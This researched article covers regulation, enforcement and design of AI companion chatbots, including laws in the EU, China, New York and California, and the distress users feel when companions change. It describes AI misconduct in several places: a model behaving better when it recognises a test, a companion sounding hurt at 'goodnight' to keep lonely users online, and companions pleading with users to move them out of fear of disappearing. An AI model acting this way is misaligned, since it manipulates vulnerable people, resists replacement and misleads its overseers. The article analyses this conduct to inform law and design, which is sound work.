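A capable model might also recognise the test, since two tidy profiles and a message about choosing AI over a sister look a lot like a benchmark. It may then behave better than it does in ordinary use. In the revised Spec, OpenAI tells GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation. But a model that behaves well only when it expects someone to check could ignore that instruction.

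Testers can make a test harder for the companion to detect by placing the message deep in a real, donated conversation, with its typing errors and changes of subject. They can also compare the results with the companion's replies to consenting users in ordinary use. If the companion urges isolated people to stay, and does so in 2% of tests but 15% of similar real conversations, the company should act on the 15% figure.

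## What does the law require of companion systems?

China, the European Union and a growing number of American states now limit what companions may do. They differ most in how they treat adults. China restricts emotional dependence at any age, whereas American companion laws mostly require notices and crisis referrals for adults and reserve limits on emotional pressure for minors. The EU bans any AI system from manipulating people in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

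| Law | In force | Main demands | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | No seriously harmful manipulation or exploitation of certain vulnerabilities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Regular notices that the companion is an AI; crisis referrals | $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | AI notices where users might be misled; a crisis protocol; breaks for known minors | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if greater |
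| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Limits on dependence and manipulation; reminders; easy exit; no virtual partners for minors | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and suspension of the service |
| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | None of twelve "unsafe" features for minors | $25,000 per violation, plus damages and surrender of any profits from it |
| California, Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, but mostly from 1 July | Age checks, limits on use by minors, risk assessments and audits | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |

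### Which systems count as companions?

Most people who seek company from AI use a general assistant, so a law that covered only apps sold as companions would miss most of them.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, defines companion systems by what they can do. It covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs," including by sustaining a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, some video game characters, and simple voice assistants. CalMatters (2025) gives ChatGPT as an example of a covered chatbot. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, also expect SB 243 to reach some general chatbots. Adam's Law itself, the state's second companion statute, uses the same definition.

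New York's first law is narrower. *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these with "and," so a system apparently has to do all three. It also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. The developer of a general assistant could rely on that exemption, though less convincingly if it advertises the assistant for companionship.

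New York's second law largely closes that loophole. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which creates Article 48, covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Tools for customer service, efficiency, research or technical help are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. Systems that a business uses internally are exempt even if they can.

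China's Interim Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't provide such interaction. An assistant that becomes a user's confidant might therefore lose the exemption, but the Measures don't specify when. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that China's leading AI companies removed the personas that users had built for companionship and left their general assistants unchanged.

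The EU's ban applies to every AI system, so it covers companions without having to define them. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives a general-purpose chatbot as an example and expects providers to build in safeguards against manipulation before releasing one. Open-source systems aren't exempt from the ban. The guidelines don't bind courts, and *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that authorities must assess each case separately.

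### What every user gets

By 1 September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on AI companions, and nine of the laws take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

New York's Article 47 has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. It requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues (Counsel Stack, *§ 1702*, 2026). The state attorney general enforces the law, and WSHU (2025) reports that the fines will help pay for suicide prevention.

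California requires a notice that a companion chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person might think it was. But an operator can't offer a companion without a crisis protocol, which it must publish. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without identifying anyone.

China's rules for adults go further. They require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full Measures. Companies must also let people leave easily. When a user asks to exit, for instance by voice or by typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. This probably rules out "before you go, I want to say one more thing," the tactic that kept people longest in the farewell experiment.

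The EU separately requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) was written mainly for social media and search engines, so it covers only some chatbots. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Those duties wouldn't stop a companion from making a user feel guilty, because messages that do this aren't illegal content.

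### What minors get

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Article 48 on 28 October 2026. It bans twelve features for users under 18, including several that companies have treated as selling points. A companion may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or experiencing human emotions
- imply that it has a personal relationship with the user
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
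- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- encourage secrecy or isolation

An operator may offer these features only to users it has confirmed are adults, and a user's own claim to be an adult isn't enough. Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that all users not confirmed as adults get the child's version.

In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck warns that several of the ban's categories are broad or undefined, making it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." A reply to the student who failed an exam could easily cross that line, since "I think your parents will understand" is arguably a personal opinion.

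California's Adam's Law requires operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child gets no notifications, no lasting conversational memory, and at most an hour per session and two hours a day. Memory rules are slightly looser from age 16. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour by the companion, such as claiming to feel emotion, discouraging breaks, encouraging users to rely on it for emotional support, and asking for gifts to keep the relationship going.

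The timetable seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. On 1 January 2027 Adam's Law removes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including a break reminder every three hours, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. Operators have until 2029 to complete their first audit, and those with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Many specialised companion apps probably won't need an audit before then.

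China bars companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Other companion services need a parent's consent for children under 14 and must have a mode for minors with time limits and parental controls.

Connecticut is unusually strict. According to Tobey and colleagues, the state forbids a company from offering a companion to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions, even if none has happened.

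### Rules that require close observation

A companion system needs only a clock to send a required notice every three hours. To comply with a ban on claiming to have feelings, it has to control what it says, but it doesn't need to know anything about the user except perhaps their age. Other duties require the system to judge the user's state.

Crisis rules are usually triggered by what a user writes. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. Oregon's law goes further and requires the companion to step in again if the user keeps expressing such thoughts after receiving crisis resources, so the system has to track whether it has already given those resources.

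China requires the most of companion systems. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must promptly produce calming content and encourage the person to seek help. The company must ask users for the details of a guardian or emergency contact, and if a user's life is in danger, it must intervene and contact that person. If users show signs of excessive dependence, it must also warn them that they are talking to an AI.

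A company would have to track a person's habits across many conversations to detect dependence. It could use the same record to find people who have trouble leaving. The Measures offer some protection by letting users delete their chat histories and by requiring separate consent before a company trains a model on sensitive personal information. But the consent rule covers only training, so it doesn't stop a companion from using stored notes about a lonely user to shape its replies.

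New York and California both limit companions' use of memory with minors, but only California explicitly exempts information needed to keep a child safe. New York bars a companion from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal life if it came from an earlier session or is more than twelve hours old. If a 15-year-old mentioned suicide on Monday, a companion that took this into account on Wednesday might break New York's law, unless the attorney general's regulations resolve the problem.

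### Enforcement so far

Italy took the best-known action against a companion app. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile users. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for processing the data, had given users inadequate privacy information, and had no working age checks. These findings concern data protection, and the Garante didn't find that Replika had manipulated anyone or made them dependent.

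Plaintiffs in American cases have made serious allegations, but courts have made few findings. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024, alleging that the app had drawn him into a harmful attachment. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Whether such output is protected could matter if companies challenge New York's bans on opinions and flattery. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the companion had contributed to the death.

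In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI. According to Levy, they allege that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults, violating state consumer protection laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law nationally, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they assess and limit the risks of companions. Just Security reports that nearly a year later the inquiry had not led to any rule, settlement or enforcement action.

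China's rules had a faster effect. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down their user-built personas on the day the Measures took effect, after ten days' notice. But smaller apps kept operating, and Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed users to Maoxiang, its own companion app, whose privacy policy says only that it "may" verify ages. The shutdowns show that large companies took the rules seriously, but not that any of their personas had broken them.

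### If a companion learns to sound hurt

Suppose a companion learns that one lonely user stays longer when it sounds hurt, and starts answering "goodnight" with "I suppose I'm easy to leave." The user's age and location largely determine whether this is illegal.

| User | Most relevant rule | What the authorities would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Minor in New York, from January 2027 | Article 48 | The companion suggested that it had human emotions or made an emotional appeal |
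| Minor in California, from July 2027 | Adam's Law | The companion claimed emotion or discouraged breaks, and the operator hadn't taken reasonable measures to prevent this |
| Verified adult in New York or California | No companion rule against the tactic itself | A breach of general consumer law |
| Anyone in China | Interim Measures, Articles 8, 10 and 19 | Manipulation that harmed the user's interests, a forbidden design goal, or obstruction of the user's exit |
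| Anyone in the EU | AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative technique that distorted the user's behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm |

A case would be easiest to prove in New York. Brinsa notes that the sponsor's memo for Article 48 describes chatbots that feign sadness to keep young users talking. The attorney general would need little more than a transcript and evidence that the user was a minor, and wouldn't have to show that the companion had learned anything or that the user was lonely. Article 48 would also protect adults whose ages the operator hadn't checked. From July 2027, California will also protect adults if the operator chooses not to determine its users' ages.

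Oregon and Washington will also restrict simulated abandonment from January 2027, according to Just Security, but only for minors. Other American adults would mostly have to rely on general consumer law. To prove that a practice is unfair under federal law, the Federal Trade Commission would have to show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Ten extra minutes of conversation would be unlikely to meet that test, but a subscription bought out of guilt might.

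Article 8 of China's rules bans excessive catering to users that induces dependence and damages their real relationships. A companion that sounds hurt when a user says "goodnight" isn't obviously catering to them. The same article also bans using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests, which fits better. Article 19 might be easier for authorities to use if they accept "goodnight" as a request to exit, since the companion answered it with a reason to stay. They could also try to prove under Article 10 that the company had made dependence a goal of the service, but they would need evidence of how it designed or trained the companion.

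The Measures give minors and older people special protection, but not lonely adults. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the use of a single criterion for vulnerability and proposes also considering a person's mental state.

The EU's rule has the most demanding test of harm. Article 5 of the AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (quoted in Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*). The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is the aim or the effect, and under the Act's preamble the provider needn't have intended the harm. But the authorities would have to show that the technique seriously impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision, led to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. Repeatedly losing sleep or giving up a friendship might meet that test, but one late night probably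 wouldn't. According to a summary by the disability services network EPR, a second ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on the list, though a lawyer might argue that severe isolation is a social situation.

#### What evidence could a regulator obtain?

Transcripts would show what the companion wrote, but might not show why the user stayed. Suppose the user stays for 25 minutes after a hurt reply and 15 after a neutral one. That could be because the companion sounds hurt more often on evenings when the user already wants to talk. If the company randomly assigned the two kinds of reply and still found a difference, that would be much stronger evidence that the hurt replies made users stay longer. Records of that trial would also show what the company knew when it decided to keep the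 hurt replies.

A regulator could then look for signs that the companion had adapted to this person. It could compare the companion's replies to them with those sent to other users, read the stored notes, and check whether training had rewarded longer sessions. It could also ask the company to remove the notes about loneliness from a copy of the user's history and see whether the hurt replies became less common.

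Authorities don't all have the same access to evidence from companion companies. China requires companies to keep network logs and submit safety assessments, and officials can inspect a company that fails to carry out an assessment. The assessments cover how long people use the service, but Just Security notes that they don't measure emotional dependence separately. California's attorney general can demand a full audit report if there is cause, but the first reports aren't due until 2029. In New York, a court could order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

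European companies can't avoid the ban on manipulative techniques by describing a live trial as research. The Commission's guidelines allow developers to experiment with these techniques before release, but not on people in real-world conditions. If the company kept no records and the user deleted the chats, a few screenshots might be the only evidence left. They could be enough to prove a violation if the user was a minor in New York, but a European regulator would still have to establish how the companion's hurt replies had affected the user.

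## Can safeguards harm the people they protect?

A company can meet its legal duties by making its companion less warm, adding reminders, watching users for signs of trouble or blocking some of them. Each of these can hurt people who already rely on the companion. The evidence of harm is strongest for sudden changes in a companion's behaviour and weakest for reminders.

### When a companion turns cold

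In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role play from Replika without telling users first. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change to safety concerns and regulatory pressure. Besides losing sexual conversation, many users found that their companion now seemed distant. "The person I knew is gone," one user said in Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023).

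Julian De Freitas, who also led the farewell study, examined the change with other colleagues in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit and classified their tone with software.

| Posts | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
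| Total mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Total mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The researchers read 100 of the posts the software had labelled sad. In 60, users linked the sadness to changes in Replika, and in 40 of those they described losing the companion altogether. The forums didn't turn negative in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. Some users clearly suffered, but we can't tell from these figures what share did, because upset people have more reason to post.

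In a follow-up experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn, out of 100. The average was 8 if the companion stayed the same and 51 if it turned cold. If the company let people return to the old version, the average for a cold companion fell to 39. Ingram recounts in *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots* that Luka eventually offered users this option, and that its chief executive acknowledged the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful."

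An update that improves a companion can still feel like a loss. In another imagined update, the companion became able to love more than 600 other users at once, and the mourning score was 40.

### Routing and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI routed emotional messages to a different model as a safeguard. Do and colleagues report that some users complained that this interrupted established conversations and took them away from the model they preferred. These complaints can't show whether the routing left those users worse off, or whether it helped others in danger.

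The reaction to losing GPT-4o was much larger. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users after protests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a second wave of protest when OpenAI announced it would end developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026. Users called the newer models "cold" and "soulless." Some felt their companion couldn't survive on another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote one user in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026).

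Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied people in relationships with general assistants, mostly ChatGPT. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, then interviewed 13 people and surveyed 43, after discarding most of the survey's 502 responses as spam or low quality. The forum's mood had been improving before GPT-5 arrived, then began to decline, though without a sharp drop. A few people preferred the new model, including one who said their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic."

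The Replika change seems to have hurt users more than the switch to GPT-5 did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a comparison in which Replika users expressed more sadness and more often described losing the companion's whole persona.

The replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 was a product decision, so it is better evidence about abrupt change than about safeguards. Do and colleagues looked more broadly, identifying 30 disruptions on 19 platforms. Companies made half of these changes for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of the disruptions, the researchers measured how often people expressed distress on related Reddit forums from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They used three unrelated forums to account for wider trends.

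After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, a 12% rise in the odds would raise that share to about 2.2%. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, and the change in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

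The kind of change mattered more than its technical size. Some changes removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. The odds of suicidal expression rose about 46% more with these changes than with other disruptions. All five restrictions on what people could talk about were in this group, even though users could still open the app.

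These results may overstate the usual effect, because the researchers mostly chose events that had already provoked a backlash. They also used software to classify each post, and it can misclassify angry exaggeration as despair. Still, the pattern fits the Replika study, and companies that change a companion abruptly should expect some users to be in distress.

That distress doesn't prove that a company should have left the companion unchanged, since people can grieve for a model that flattered them into bad decisions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, so their attachment may be a safety problem. But that attachment is also a reason to take more care when changing the companion, because the most attached users may have the most to lose.

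### Do reminders make loneliness worse?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot, as the law now requires, could be useless or harmful. People who seek out a chatbot already know what it is. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the two researchers believe the notices could deepen the distress of isolated people by reminding them that they turned to a chatbot for lack of human company.

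Campos-Castillo also raises the possibility that reminding users they're talking to a chatbot could strengthen a wish to join it in its reality. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, she points out that a young person who died by suicide had written of this wish in a final message. One message can't show that a reminder would have made the wish stronger.

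The article is an opinion paper, so it gives a reason to test reminders but no evidence that they do harm. Reminders may do little for users who feel guilty about hurting a chatbot, but they may help children, people who are losing touch with reality, and people who open a general assistant for work and gradually start confiding in it.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning companion users to receive reminders on a fixed schedule, only during calmer conversations, or not at all. They would need to measure loneliness and distress that evening as well as time spent on the app. The wording matters too, since "I'm an AI and can't care about you" and "You've been here three hours. Is anyone around tonight?" might have opposite effects on a lonely person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders, but want to know when a service should send or withhold them.

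### Unwanted concern

To find vulnerable users, a system has to analyse what everyone tells it, including people who only wanted to complain about work. It will often be wrong, and people can feel insulted when it responds with concern. One person in the survey by Lee and colleagues felt that ChatGPT had made fun of them for "oversharing." Another said the changes to ChatGPT had taken away their ability to manage their own emotions.

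Eight of the 13 people interviewed volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD. A system trained to recognize distress from other people's writing could misread theirs, though the study didn't test this.

Some participants reworded what they wanted to say to avoid a warning or a refusal from the system. If people hide their feelings for this reason, the system will be less able to detect those in danger.

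But a system that never looks for danger will miss people who need urgent help. How sure it should be before it acts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that helping someone in real danger does 100 points of good, and that questioning a safe person does 1 point of harm. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1/101, or about 1%. If the system phones an emergency contact instead, and a mistaken call does 30 points of harm, the threshold rises to 30/130, or about 23%. A companion can therefore justify asking "Are you safe tonight?" on weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence to tell anyone else.

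### Losing the companion altogether

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by late November, and limited them to two hours a day until then. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) consider the ban necessary but report that several users called it "absolute hell."

Taking away an AI companion is probably hardest on people with few other sources of support, because they may have no one to replace it. Six of the 13 people that Lee and colleagues interviewed said that AI met emotional needs that their friends and family didn't, and about half described past trauma.

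It may still be right to withdraw a dangerous companion. Do and colleagues followed the forums for only two weeks after each change, and signs of stress were already fading. A year later, some people may be better off because they went back to friends or found a therapist, while others may have found a companion with weaker protections. Several people in the study by Lee and colleagues moved to Grok, xAI's assistant, and some praised its relative lack of guardrails. A company that measured only what happened on its own platform could count their departure as a success.

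### Who can rewrite the relationship?

Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that something may be wrong even when a company changes a companion for good reasons and nobody gets hurt, because the company can rewrite the companion and the user has no comparable say.

Lange starts from three conditions that ordinary friendships meet:

- What each friend contributes comes from that friend, and not from an outsider's specifications.
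- Nobody outside the friendship can change at will how either friend behaves.
- Nobody outside can replace one of the friends while the friendship continues.

The developer sets a companion's manner, can change it overnight, and can install a different model that inherits the old conversations. If a friend turns cold, a person can ask why and expect an answer, but a companion can't answer for a decision its developer made. Lange calls the developer's position "unilateral relationship revision power".

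Other relationships also involve outsiders. For example, parents set a nanny's hours and duties, but they can't change the nanny's temperament. If they dislike it, they have to hire someone else.

In Lange's view, the wrong comes from combining the power with a product that encourages people to expect commitment, not from the power alone. Lange compares this to a financial firm that trains its advisers to win clients' deep personal trust while keeping the right to reassign the adviser or end the service at any time. A contract line disclaiming any special relationship doesn't cancel the expectations the firm has worked to create. Users' knowledge that they are talking to software doesn't help much either, because the companion's memory and attentiveness produce the expectations anyway. Lange thinks this gives companies a serious moral reason not to build such products, though other considerations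 can outweigh it.

The argument gives little reason to oppose safeguards. The same power to change a companion lets a company make it clingier or reverse an unpopular update. If the company gave up that power but kept selling companionship, it couldn't repair a companion that had begun to encourage self-harm.

The potential for harm counts against unannounced changes. Lange recommends notice periods, independent review of updates that affect established relationships, an opt-out period, and a way for users to take their history elsewhere. These measures only reduce the problem, since the company still decides what to change.

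It is mainly aimed at companies that sell emotional bonds they won't stand behind. If a companion says "I'll always be here for you," the company should be willing to honour that promise or stop the companion from making it. Lange applies a weaker version to general assistants. A company that can foresee people using its assistant as a companion should either steer them away from this or accept some responsibility for the relationships that form.

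The argument depends on people expecting permanence, and some don't. One man who moved his companion to another service said he "had to accept that he would be a little bit different." Lange also exempts companions that run on the user's own computer, under the user's control, but nobody else can correct such a companion if it becomes dangerous.

### How users restore and move their companions

Users have some power of their own. Lee and colleagues describe "steering strategies" that people use to create a companion, keep it stable and recover it after an update.

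Some people write instructions that set the companion's personality. Others let a character emerge and then save a description of it. To keep the companion stable, both groups maintain documents about its traits, shared jokes and important events, sometimes with the companion's help, and remove old entries when the file gets too long. After an update, many repeat familiar phrases to try to bring back the old manner.

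If that fails, they may copy the documents and instructions to another service. Participants had moved companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat, and one had moved theirs to a model running on their own computer. One participant said the companion on Grok "still says all the same things," though a little less poetically.

These strategies slightly weaken Lange's claim that only the company can revise the relationship. A saved document can't recreate a retired model, and users can steer only within the limits a company sets.

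It is also not always clear whether the move was the user's idea. Several companions urged their users to transfer them, and some expressed panic or a fear of disappearing. The model may have been imitating stories about machines that fear being switched off. Whatever the cause, the user is choosing under emotional pressure, much like someone who stays online because a companion sounds hurt.

The researchers recruited mainly through communities for people with AI companions, and 11 of the 13 interviewees were women. People who gave up after an update, or were relieved to lose the companion, had little reason to take part. The study therefore describes how committed users respond and can't show how common these responses are.

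### Who should choose the mode?

The best argument for letting adults choose is that they usually know more than the system about what would help. PAIR often offered a plan to people who only wanted it to listen, and letting them select "just listen" would have prevented that mistake. Adults are also free to choose relationships that others consider unwise. Several people interviewed by Lee and colleagues said their companions had helped them work through trauma or be more patient with their families. A company that overrides users' choices may be protecting itself from lawsuits, as some participants suspected.

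The best argument for protective limits is that a companion can influence what its user chooses. Someone whose companion has told them for a year that they are always right may sincerely ask for more agreement. A person in a manic episode may want the companion's help with a reckless plan, and won't see the request as a symptom. Users also can't see how training shaped the companion, so someone who agrees to "warmth" may unknowingly be agreeing to flattery as well.

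In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would allow mature content for age-verified adults, but it abandoned the plan in March 2026. Lee and colleagues note that it did so partly because of concerns about attachment and companies' power over intimate conversations.

| Who chooses | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adult user | Knows what kind of help is welcome | May choose under the companion's influence or during a crisis |
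| System | Can respond at once, at any hour | Misreads people, and may serve the company's interests |
| Clinician | Can know the person's history and answers for mistakes | Many users don't have one or want one involved |
| Parent | Is responsible for the child | May be the person the child is afraid of |

It would be a mistake to let the user, the system or a clinician make all the decisions alone. An adult could choose the default mode, ideally on a calm day, and leave instructions for bad days, such as "If I haven't slept for two nights, don't help me plan anything expensive." The system would override that choice only when it detected signs of danger, would tell the user it was doing so, and would return to the chosen mode afterwards. A clinician could set the mode for a patient who had agreed to this.

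Parents have a stronger claim to limit the hours a child spends with a companion than to control its every reply. The student who failed the exam fears their parents' reaction. If the parents could read the conversation, or order the companion to talk only about revision, the student might stop confiding in it and have nobody else to tell. A risk to the student's life would justify involving an adult, but that adult needn't always be a parent.

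### Notice, gradual change and a supported ending

Companies could make necessary changes less painful. Do and colleagues found that companies had given adequate notice of only 10 of the 30 disruptions, and practical help with only eight. The company behind Soulmate, a companion app, announced the app's closure about a week ahead but offered users no help. Inflection, by contrast, let users of its assistant Pi export their conversations.

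Practical help seems to matter. The odds of lonely posts rose about 49% more when a company offered no help than when it offered some. The evidence on advance notice is mixed. Do and colleagues detected no difference in distress at the moment of change, but they cite an experiment by Kim and others in which warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially if they were more attached. A week's notice without practical help may only give people time to dread the ending.

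Changing a companion gradually might also make the change less distressing. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that users are more likely to feel they have lost a companion when an update alters many of its recognisable traits at once. By that reasoning, a company could reduce flattery first and leave the companion's humour, name and memories unchanged. But this is a hypothesis, and if the company doesn't announce gradual changes, users may never realise that it is altering a relationship they rely on.

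Whether to let people return to the old version is a harder decision. The option reduced mourning in the experiment on imagined updates, but it also raised the mourning score from 8 to 16 when the companion hadn't changed at all, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed posts from five Reddit forums and found that people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to fix the companion, while people who had chosen to end the relationship showed more closure. A company might therefore offer the old version after a change of style, but say plainly that a dangerous behaviour won't return.

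When Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote, no major platform had deliberately designed an ending for its companions. They suggest companions that tell users from the start how long they will last, and that help people practise skills they can use with others. For an existing companion, a company could give a month's notice, let people save their conversations, and offer a last conversation. The companion shouldn't plead, but it shouldn't turn cold either, since in the UK trials the coldest AI left the largest share of people feeling worse about it after a goodbye. It could remind the student of the sister who helped last time, and offer to help write her a message before the service closes.
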